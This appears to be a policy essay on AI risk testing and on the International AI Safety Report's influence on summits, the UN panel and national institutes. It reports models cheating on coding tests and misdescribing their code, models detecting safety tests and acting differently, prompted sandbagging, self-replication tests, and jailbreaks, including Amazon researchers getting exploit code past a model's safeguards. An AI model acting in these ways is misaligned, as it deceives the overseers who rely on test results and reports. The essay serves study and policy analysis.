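The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, although only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly. A model can have a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor and still give fewer wrong answers. For example, if the share of correct answers rose from 50% to 60% while the hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59%, wrong answers would fall from 25% of all questions to about 24%.

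Other measures give very different figures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the company had changed the figure to 2% within hours. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model almost certainly measure different things, so a government rule requiring "a hallucination rate below 5%" would demand very little unless it named the test.

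### Ability, inclination and loss of control

A system needs the ability, the inclination and the opportunity to escape human control. Capability evaluations test the ability and work much like cyber tests. An agent that cannot carry out a long plan without help is unlikely to escape control, whatever its inclination. A clear failure on such a test is reassuring, as long as the testers gave the agent a fair chance to succeed.

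Good results on a propensity evaluation are less reassuring. Testers have to stage situations in which a model could misbehave, and they can stage only a few of those it will meet in use. They also have to read the results closely. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of whether models cheat on programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. The tester at first thought the automatic grader had mistakenly recorded some runs as cheating, but a closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match its code.

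Opportunity depends on how the customer deploys the model. A company might let an agent draft emails that a person reads before sending, or it might give the agent company passwords and leave it running overnight. Testers can try both arrangements, but they cannot know before release which one customers will choose.

### When a model recognises a test

Another problem with propensity evaluations is that models increasingly recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

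In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in real use. People usually worry about the opposite gap, in which models behave better when they recognise a test and testers approve a model they should have stopped.

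Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the objective of the test changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

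The tests seem to have made these six models look more dangerous than they are, which is only mildly good news. If wrong guesses about the objective lower the score and correct ones raise it, the gap could close and then reverse as models get better at guessing. The tests would then make models look safer than they are, and the scores alone would not show when the change had happened. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap directly.

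The LessWrong experiment may be an early example of the reversal. In one test environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covered only one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive. peralice picked that change from an earlier post as the most "telling". The result also fits OpenAI's, because the added line both announced a test and hinted at what the benchmark measured.

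Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models, using tools that interpret their internal activity. An automated judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the other results for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

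The research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

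Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or collect evidence outside them. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring internal use shows how models behave on real work, though a company's own engineers are not typical customers.

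### Why labour markets and human autonomy need other evidence

Even a perfect test of a model could not show how it will affect employment, because that also depends on how employers and customers respond. If a new model halves the time a translator needs for each page, an agency with 100 translators could dismiss 50 of them, or it could cut its prices, win twice as much work and keep everyone.

Tests can still provide a partial proxy. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version to compare models. A high score on accounting tasks would give economists a reason to watch accountants' jobs, but they could not learn from it whether firms will trust the model with their accounts, who will check the work, or what will happen to pay.

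Field trials come closer. A call centre could give an AI assistant to a random half of its staff and compare the two groups' output, errors and earnings after six months. Such a trial can show what effects the assistant has inside one firm, but not what happens to competitors that lose customers. It also leaves out the people the firm would have hired without the assistant, because they are in neither group.

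Usage data covers far more people. A developer's records can show which tasks users hand over to AI and whether they ask for advice or finished work. But the developer controls the records, and they do not show what users would have done without AI.

Harms to human autonomy can take longer to appear than a test before release can last. The study of clinicians who became worse at finding tumours without AI compared their performance before and after three months of using it. A test of the software alone could not have found that effect.

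Testers can measure some likely causes of dependence instead. They can state a false belief and see whether the model agrees, or tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving and see whether it tries to keep them talking. These tests are cheap enough to run on every new model, but somebody still has to establish how strongly the results predict dependence in real users. A developer could also release a model to a few thousand people and follow them for several months before offering it to everyone. That would delay sales, and it would miss effects that appear only when nearly everybody uses the model, such as a change in what employers expect of school leavers.

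### The evaluation gap

Even when a risk can be tested before release, the result may not carry over to real use. One of several reasons Bengio and colleagues give for this evaluation gap is that AI abilities are uneven. At the end of 2025, leading systems could answer expert questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. A person who passes a hard examination can usually do easier work in the same field, but it is unsafe to assume the same of an AI system.

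Models also exploit loopholes in tests, which can inflate their scores. More computing power per answer can improve a model's performance on complex problems, so a tester with a small budget may underestimate what a richer user could do with it. Developers also keep refining models after initial training, so early tests may be run on a version that customers never use.

In one study described in the second edition, researchers tuned models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but scored similarly on standard benchmarks. If an original model gave 15 wrong answers out of 100, its warm version would give between 25 and 45. A company that checked only the benchmarks would have missed the extra errors. A business might reasonably want a warmer customer service chatbot without knowing that warmth affects accuracy.

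The researchers found the extra errors by testing too, using tests that resembled the intended use more closely, so the study does not make benchmarks useless. Better tests may therefore narrow part of the evaluation gap, but only for uses that somebody has thought of.

### Does safety belong to the model at all?

A week after the first edition came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the Report mistakenly treated safety as a property of the technology. Dobbe draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system in use, including the software, its operators, their working rules and their surroundings. The first edition's glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as an interface or a content filter, which leaves out the people. It defined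 safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which again focuses on the model.

Dobbe mainly objects that this approach confuses safety with reliability. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority. It is not necessary either. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive new measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Similarly, a law firm could safely use a model with a high hallucination rate if it checked every citation, while a benefits office that checks nothing could do harm even with the best model in the table.

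Dobbe also objects to describing malfunctions as "unintended harm". Ordinary users cannot foresee a model's faults, but once developers know about them, the harm is foreseeable and they should prevent it. Dobbe argues that adding filters to a finished model is not enough, because engineers should start from what is safe in a particular setting and work back to what the model must do. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms and recommends simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

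In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues accept part of this. They discuss field testing, which examines a system under real conditions, and system safety analysis, which looks for hazards in how technology, people and organisations interact. The first edition also mentioned system safety, as Dobbe acknowledged, but not in its executive summary. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the second edition, and one of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had worked with Dobbe on hazard analysis methods for AI.

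The objection is weakest for malicious use, because nobody can reduce the risk by retraining a terrorist group's members or changing its working rules. If a model gives no useful help with a weapon, it isn't dangerous in that respect in any setting, so testing the model alone is useful. Measures outside the model still matter, such as DNA sellers screening their orders, but they do not make the test pointless.

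Much of Dobbe's case still holds for reliability, and even more of it for jobs and autonomy, despite the Report's answer. Recommending field tests does not settle who will run them. A hospital can study how its own doctors use a model but cannot see how the developer trained it, and the developer cannot examine each of the thousands of organisations that buy the model. A test before release can help the hospital choose between two models, but someone still has to watch its doctors use the chosen model before the hospital relies on it.

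## What did the AI summits and the United Nations take from the Report?

Governments endorsed the Report at the first two of the four AI summits and left it out of their declarations at the last two. None of the summit texts divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and none cites the Report as a reason to test a model. The Report had a more visible effect on the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Bengio and others involved in the Report helped write.

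| Summit | On the Report | On risks | On testing | Degree of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Countries "welcomed" the plan for it | "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | Governments to test new models before release | Endorsing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders intend to use it "to guide and align" policies | Chemical and biological weapons, evading human oversight | Shared guidelines and datasets | Endorsing |
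| Paris, February 2025 | No mention | Digital divides, market concentration, jobs, energy, false information | No mention of testing models | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No mention | "potential security aspects", demand for energy | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None |

### Bletchley: testing came before the Report

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They were concerned about misuse and control of AI, "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and feared that AI could amplify disinformation. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing and put testing tools on their own agenda.

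The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) endorsed the Report a day later, before any of it had been written. The participants disagreed about which risks to put first. Some proposed standards for how often a machine may fail, or tests after deployment because some risks depend on the setting. Both ideas resemble points that the Report later made about reliability and the evaluation gap.

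The agreement on testing involved fewer countries. Ten countries and the EU joined companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a plan to test new models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks", according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China had agreed to the declaration the day before but was not part of the testing plan.

No other summit text comes as close to the Report's three categories. Malicious use could fall under national security, malfunctions under safety, and systemic risks under societal risks, but the governments did not define these terms. The phrase is also six months older than the interim report, so if there was any borrowing, the Report borrowed from the summit.

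### Seoul: the strongest endorsement

The ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley also signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they intended to use "assessments such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". The wording gives them wide discretion, but this is the only summit text in which governments say that the Report should affect what they do.

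The leaders also praised the new safety institutes and proposed exchanging evaluations or creating them together, but they did not connect these plans to the Report. An institute could have followed the whole annex without looking at the Report's list of risks.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, which the Australian government includes in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers "note" the interim report, a weaker term in diplomatic language than "welcome", and look forward to the final version. China, Brazil and Ireland had attended the Bletchley summit but did not sign this statement.

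The ministers named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. A system might help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The interim report covered both, but the ministers did not simply copy its list, which had 13 headings. They left out cyberattacks, which governments had singled out at Bletchley. The interim report had come out only that month, but it may still have had some influence, because governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel had a chance to comment on drafts.

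The ministers also mentioned AI's energy use and the retraining of workers, but they treated these as matters for innovation policy. Their plans for testing concerned frontier models. They hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) presented this as the first agreement of its kind. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds.

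### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit.

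AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the commitments, a company must assess its models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and check how close each model comes to them. It must also say in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

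The text does not list the severe risks. Governments may advise on the thresholds, but each company decides which risks need one. If one company set a threshold only for biological weapons and another only for cyberattacks, both could keep every promise in the text without testing for the risk the other chose.

The commitments do narrow the choice of risks by requiring that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A developer can meet this requirement for hacking with a test that produces a score, but would struggle to meet it for fading skills or lost jobs. The companies also promised to prioritise research on societal risks, but that promise does not require a threshold. The commitments therefore gave companies a reason to concentrate on malicious use and dangerous capabilities, regardless of what the Report listed.

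The Report does not appear in the commitments, but the companies promised to take account of the science of identifying AI risks. That science would include the Report, though the promise does not require anyone to use it. Bengio welcomed the commitments, especially the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said regulation would have to accompany them.

Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

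### Paris: similar subjects without the Report

The first edition came out 12 days before the Paris summit, but leaders did not mention it in their joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments, but said nothing about testing models.

Even so, the Paris statement covers five of the six headings in the first edition's chapter on systemic risks, omitting only privacy. Leaders wanted to reduce digital divides, avoid market concentration, prepare for changes in work and make AI environmentally sustainable, and they raised the protection of intellectual property.

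This is weak evidence of borrowing, because the leaders named other sources for their priorities, including UN resolutions, a UNESCO recommendation and the work of the OECD. Governments had also discussed competition, employment and energy for decades before the Report. Of the five headings that match the Paris text, the 2026 edition kept only labour markets. If the summits had shaped the Report's categories, one would expect it to have kept more of them.

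Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused (Business Standard, 2025). The UK had commissioned the Report and was running its secretariat at the time, so a refusal to sign a summit statement does not reliably show what a government thinks of the Report.

### New Delhi: praise from the host, silence in the declaration

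India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi summit's declaration about two weeks after the Report's second edition appeared. The declaration's seven themes are mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, such as access to computing resources and skills. Its security section supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of benchmarks that countries can adapt. The declaration does not mention misuse, loss of control or testing before release.

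The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, while the ministry's list has 92 names, including the UK and Russia.

In the launch announcement two weeks earlier, carried by PR Newswire, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had been much more specific, praising the Report's coverage of model evaluations, "dangerous capability thresholds" and if-then commitments. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also welcomed the Report. India, the summit's host, had endorsed the Report, including its coverage of testing, but either failed to get this into the declaration or did not try. When 90 countries have to agree on a text, they tend to remove anything that one of them dislikes, and one of the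 90 had just declined to back the Report.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two further promises that companies made in New Delhi: to produce evidence about how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, and to help build evaluations for languages and cultures that existing tests neglect.

The promise about jobs fits the Report's heading on labour markets. The promise about languages is closer to "bias and underrepresentation", a heading in the interim report, but the 2026 edition had just dropped that subject from its list. A clearer precedent is the Seoul ministers' request for testing methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity". These promises could lead to new tests, but nothing in the announcement ties them to the Report.

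### Why did the United States stop backing the Report?

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US government had commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final one. The government had given no public explanation when the edition came out. The Department of Commerce, which had been named in the first edition, did not respond to a journalist who asked about the decision.

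The government may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements in general. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration a few weeks later, but this is only weak evidence against a general withdrawal, because the declaration is non-binding and favours voluntary measures.

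The decision did not affect the content, which Bengio and colleagues controlled, and American testers can still read it.

Without an American member on the Expert Advisory Panel, the Report has lost a route into the US government. Nobody in the Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, now has the task of promoting the Report's findings. This could reduce its influence in the US, but only if it was already influencing American tests.

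### The Singapore Consensus: borrowing by overlapping authors

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) "builds on" the Report by its own description. It also draws on 13 other sets of priorities, including ones from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Report is listed first among the sources, but any given proposal could have come from any of them.

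Song and colleagues sort research by the stage at which it is useful. "Risk assessment" covers how to measure the likelihood and severity of a harm. "Development" covers how to specify what a system should do, build it and verify that it does so. "Control" covers monitoring and intervention after deployment. They credit the Report for this approach, which engineers call defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. They adopted the Report's thinking about managing risks but not its three categories of risk.

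Sorting by stage makes sense for a research agenda because one method often works against several harms. For example, a company could use a reliable method of monitoring AI agents to catch a criminal misusing one, or to notice that an agent has misread an honest instruction. Under the Report's categories, that method would appear twice, under malicious use and under malfunctions. Sorting by stage also has boundary cases. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons counts as development if it is part of the system, and as control if it sits outside.

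A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of "misuse and malfunction incidents" had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes research on patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

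The new version also has an index that groups the priorities by policy area, which is much closer to a testing agenda. The table pairs each of the index's seven areas with the nearest subject in the Report's second edition, though the matches are approximate.

| Area in the 2026 Singapore index | Example of a test or study it calls for | Nearest subject in the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of offensive hacking ability | Cyberattacks |
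| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies with practical thresholds | Biological and chemical risks |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Measuring how often the harm occurs | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Real-world trials with a gradual release | Risks to human autonomy |
| AI agents in the economy | Attacks on several agents working together | Reliability challenges |
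| Open-weight models | Retraining a model for harm before its release | Open-weight models, in the risk management chapter |
| Loss of control and oversight of automated AI development | Tests that work even if the model recognises them | Loss of control |

Labour markets have no area of their own, and neither does influence and manipulation, although work on sycophancy appears under mental health. The mental health proposal goes furthest beyond testing a model alone. A developer would release a model gradually and study its effects on people, much as drug companies do in clinical trials.

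Of the texts discussed here, the Singapore documents have the best-documented borrowing from the Report. It is still only borrowing, because the contributors recommend tests without committing anyone to run them. Some of the same people also worked on the Report and the Singapore documents. Bengio helped to lead both Singapore documents, and Sören Mindermann, who coordinated the writing of both, was affiliated with the Report in 2025. An independent group that chose the same priorities would be better evidence of the Report's influence.

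The meetings may matter more as a way to reach testers. Staff from the UK, Japanese and Korean institutes contributed in both years, as did people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They could take ideas from the Report back to work but also bring their existing tests into the consensus.

### The UN panel and its seven domains

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. In Paris, governments repeated their commitment to set up the panel and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses opportunities as well as risks, so its mandate is wider than the Report's. Its members come from all five of the UN's regional groups.

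The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its seven domains are mostly areas of life and policy, while the International AI Safety Report's categories are based on how harm occurs. Going by their names, the domains and categories match up roughly as follows.

| UN domain | Nearest match in the Report |
|---|---|
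| AI science, advances and trajectories | No risk category; the Report reviews capabilities separately |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | No risk category |
| Economic implications | Systemic risks: labour markets |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Malicious use: cyberattacks and weapons; the environment was a systemic risk until 2026 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Malicious use: influence and manipulation; bias and privacy had headings until 2026 |
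| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Systemic risks: human autonomy; malicious use: abusive images |
| Management, governance and reliability | Malfunctions: reliability; also the chapter on risk management |

The UN's list has room for several subjects that the Report dropped, which fits the writers' stated wish to complement the panel's work. None of the seven domains is named after loss of control, though it could belong under security or reliability. Bengio did raise it at the launch, where, according to Xinhua, he warned that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". That warning follows the Report's distinction between malfunctions and malicious use more closely than the domains do.

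A tester would find the domains harder to use than the Report's headings. An institute could tell from "Human rights, information and democracy" what to protect, but not whether to look for a propagandist, a biased model or a gradual change in how people get their news. Each would need a different study.

The two reviews are most clearly alike in how they describe the problem facing governments. The panel warns that "by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act", which is one half of the Report's evidence dilemma. Bengio took part in both reviews, so the similarity probably has a common source, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected reviews would be.

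Bengio makes the final decisions on the Report, but at the UN he is co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Ressa's message at the launch was about the benefits humanity will miss if AI continues on its present course, and the forces driving its development.

The panel's assessment was meant to give governments a common starting point at the first Global Dialogue. It was released five days before the Dialogue was due to open in Geneva on 6 July, which left delegates little time to plan anything new in response. The panel also intends to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects, and one followed in September 2026.

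Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. If a third edition of the International AI Safety Report is ready for that summit, governments will receive two scientific reviews of AI at about the same time, both bearing Bengio's name but listing different risks.

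## Which risks do national institutes test?

The British and American institutes test mainly for malicious use, especially whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute also tests for loss of control and studies manipulation and some effects on society. The American institute's published priorities leave out loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Neither institute sorts its work into the Report's categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, although both cover some of the same subjects.

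### The UK institute's first agenda

The UK institute's founding document, from November 2023, named four areas for evaluation: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and trust in democratic institutions.

A paper on the institute's approach followed in February 2024. It kept societal impacts and split misuse into two lines of testing, one for chemistry and biology and one for hacking. Testers of "autonomous systems" would check whether a model could copy itself online, deceive people or build a more powerful model. Another team would try to break models' safeguards. So the institute had most of its current agenda three months before the interim report came out.

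The UK AI Safety Institute published its first results in May 2024, days after the interim report, on five unnamed language models. Several answered more than 600 expert-written questions about chemistry and biology roughly as well as people with PhD-level training. Several also solved hacking puzzles meant for school pupils but struggled with those for university students. Two could finish short tasks as agents, but not longer ones that needed planning. All five were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The results covered misuse, autonomy and safeguards but not societal impacts, so testing in that area was already behind the rest of the agenda.

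### A new name and a narrower scope

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* adds that the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

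Observers took the change as a sign that the institute would not focus on biased algorithms. The Report's first edition, published two weeks earlier, had a heading for bias, which stayed in the Report for another year. The institute therefore narrowed its scope on bias before the Report did, even though part of the Report's secretariat works at the institute.

The UK AI Security Institute now lists six risk domains, and the list may change with input from government, society and the security services. "Cyber misuse", "dual-use science" and "criminal misuse" cover most of what the Report calls malicious use, and "human influence" covers manipulation. "Societal resilience" concerns risks that emerge when people deploy advanced AI widely and it interacts with the economy and society. This is very close to the Report's definition of systemic risks.

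"Autonomous systems" covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The Report would put a criminal who sets an agent loose and an agent that escapes by itself in different categories. Testers have less need to separate the two, because in both cases the danger depends on whether the agent can copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down.

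The institute uses the name "dual-use science", as do the interim report and the UK government's earlier discussion paper, so we can't tell from the name who borrowed from whom. The institute has no domain for ordinary unreliability. A security-focused institute has little reason to check whether a chatbot gets a bereavement fare wrong, and private companies already publish error rates.

For criminal misuse, staff at the UK AI Security Institute first ask how AI can help criminals now and how it could help them later. With advice from government specialists in serious crime, they look for the stages of a crime where AI would help most, then test models on those stages. In a romance scam, for example, a fraudster finds a lonely person, exchanges messages with them for months and then asks for money. The messages take the most work, so a useful test would measure how long a model can keep up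 a false identity rather than whether it can explain a bank transfer.

### What the UK institute has found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. Models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. When testers prompted them to, models could also sometimes sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. The institute found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate or sandbag.

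The rise to 60% is in what models can do, and doesn't show whether they would choose to do it. The models made no spontaneous attempts, but this is only mildly reassuring because they may have recognised that they were being tested.

techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, cited the Report's first edition when it described the institute's work on human control. The link is techUK's own. It shows that people in the industry read the two agendas side by side, but the institute had planned to test for self-replication since at least February 2024.

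Models completed about a tenth of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. The institute later called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. By December 2026 OpenAI's models had solved what AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* describes as the hardest UK cybersecurity test. Once models solve a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which of two strong models is more dangerous, so they have to build a harder one. That takes specialists' time, so an institute can spend more of its budget on a domain each year without changing its agenda.

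The institute's work on society relies more on surveys and experiments with people. It found that people increasingly use AI to research political issues and that models are becoming more persuasive. In one of its studies, researchers trained models to be more persuasive about politics. The models became up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate, so a test of persuasion alone would have missed the loss of accuracy. A 2025 survey found that nearly one in ten people in the UK used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. This measures how many people might become dependent on AI, but not how many are already dependent.

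### The American body's shorter list

The American body began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the department re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that the center would be industry's main government contact for testing.

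In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Some agencies still used the old term (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate, which gives priority to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also includes comparing American systems with adversaries' systems, and checking adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes a model's behaviour when someone uses a secret trigger.

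The word "demonstrable" favours risks that a tester can show on a model in a laboratory, such as hacking. It suits loss of control less well, since experts disagree about whether the danger will ever exist, and it almost rules out slow changes in jobs or skills. The mandate does mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A test for hidden triggers could also detect a model that had learned to deceive people without anyone planning it, so the center may be learning about loss of control without calling it that.

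CAISI's best-known published work compares Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These measurements of weak safeguards are useful, but the government department that chose the comparison also promotes American technology, so it was unlikely to start with a test that American models fail.

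By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings.

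The center signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center has since renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The department's announcement names no other sources for its testing agenda.

Funding may explain part of the difference from the UK. The British institute's predecessor started with £100 million, while the American institute received $10 million in March 2024. An institute that can afford to test only a few domains would probably choose the ones its national security agencies worry about, regardless of what other risks a longer list included.

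### How tests delayed two American releases

In June 2026 the US government sought limits on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI while it examined them. Hacking was the main concern in both cases.

On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up voluntary vetting of models for national security risks, for up to 30 days before release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order almost entirely in terms of cybersecurity. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. They also had to set the level at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Both disputes began before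 the 60 days were up.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted cyber defence partners. The UK institute and the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

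The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same code.

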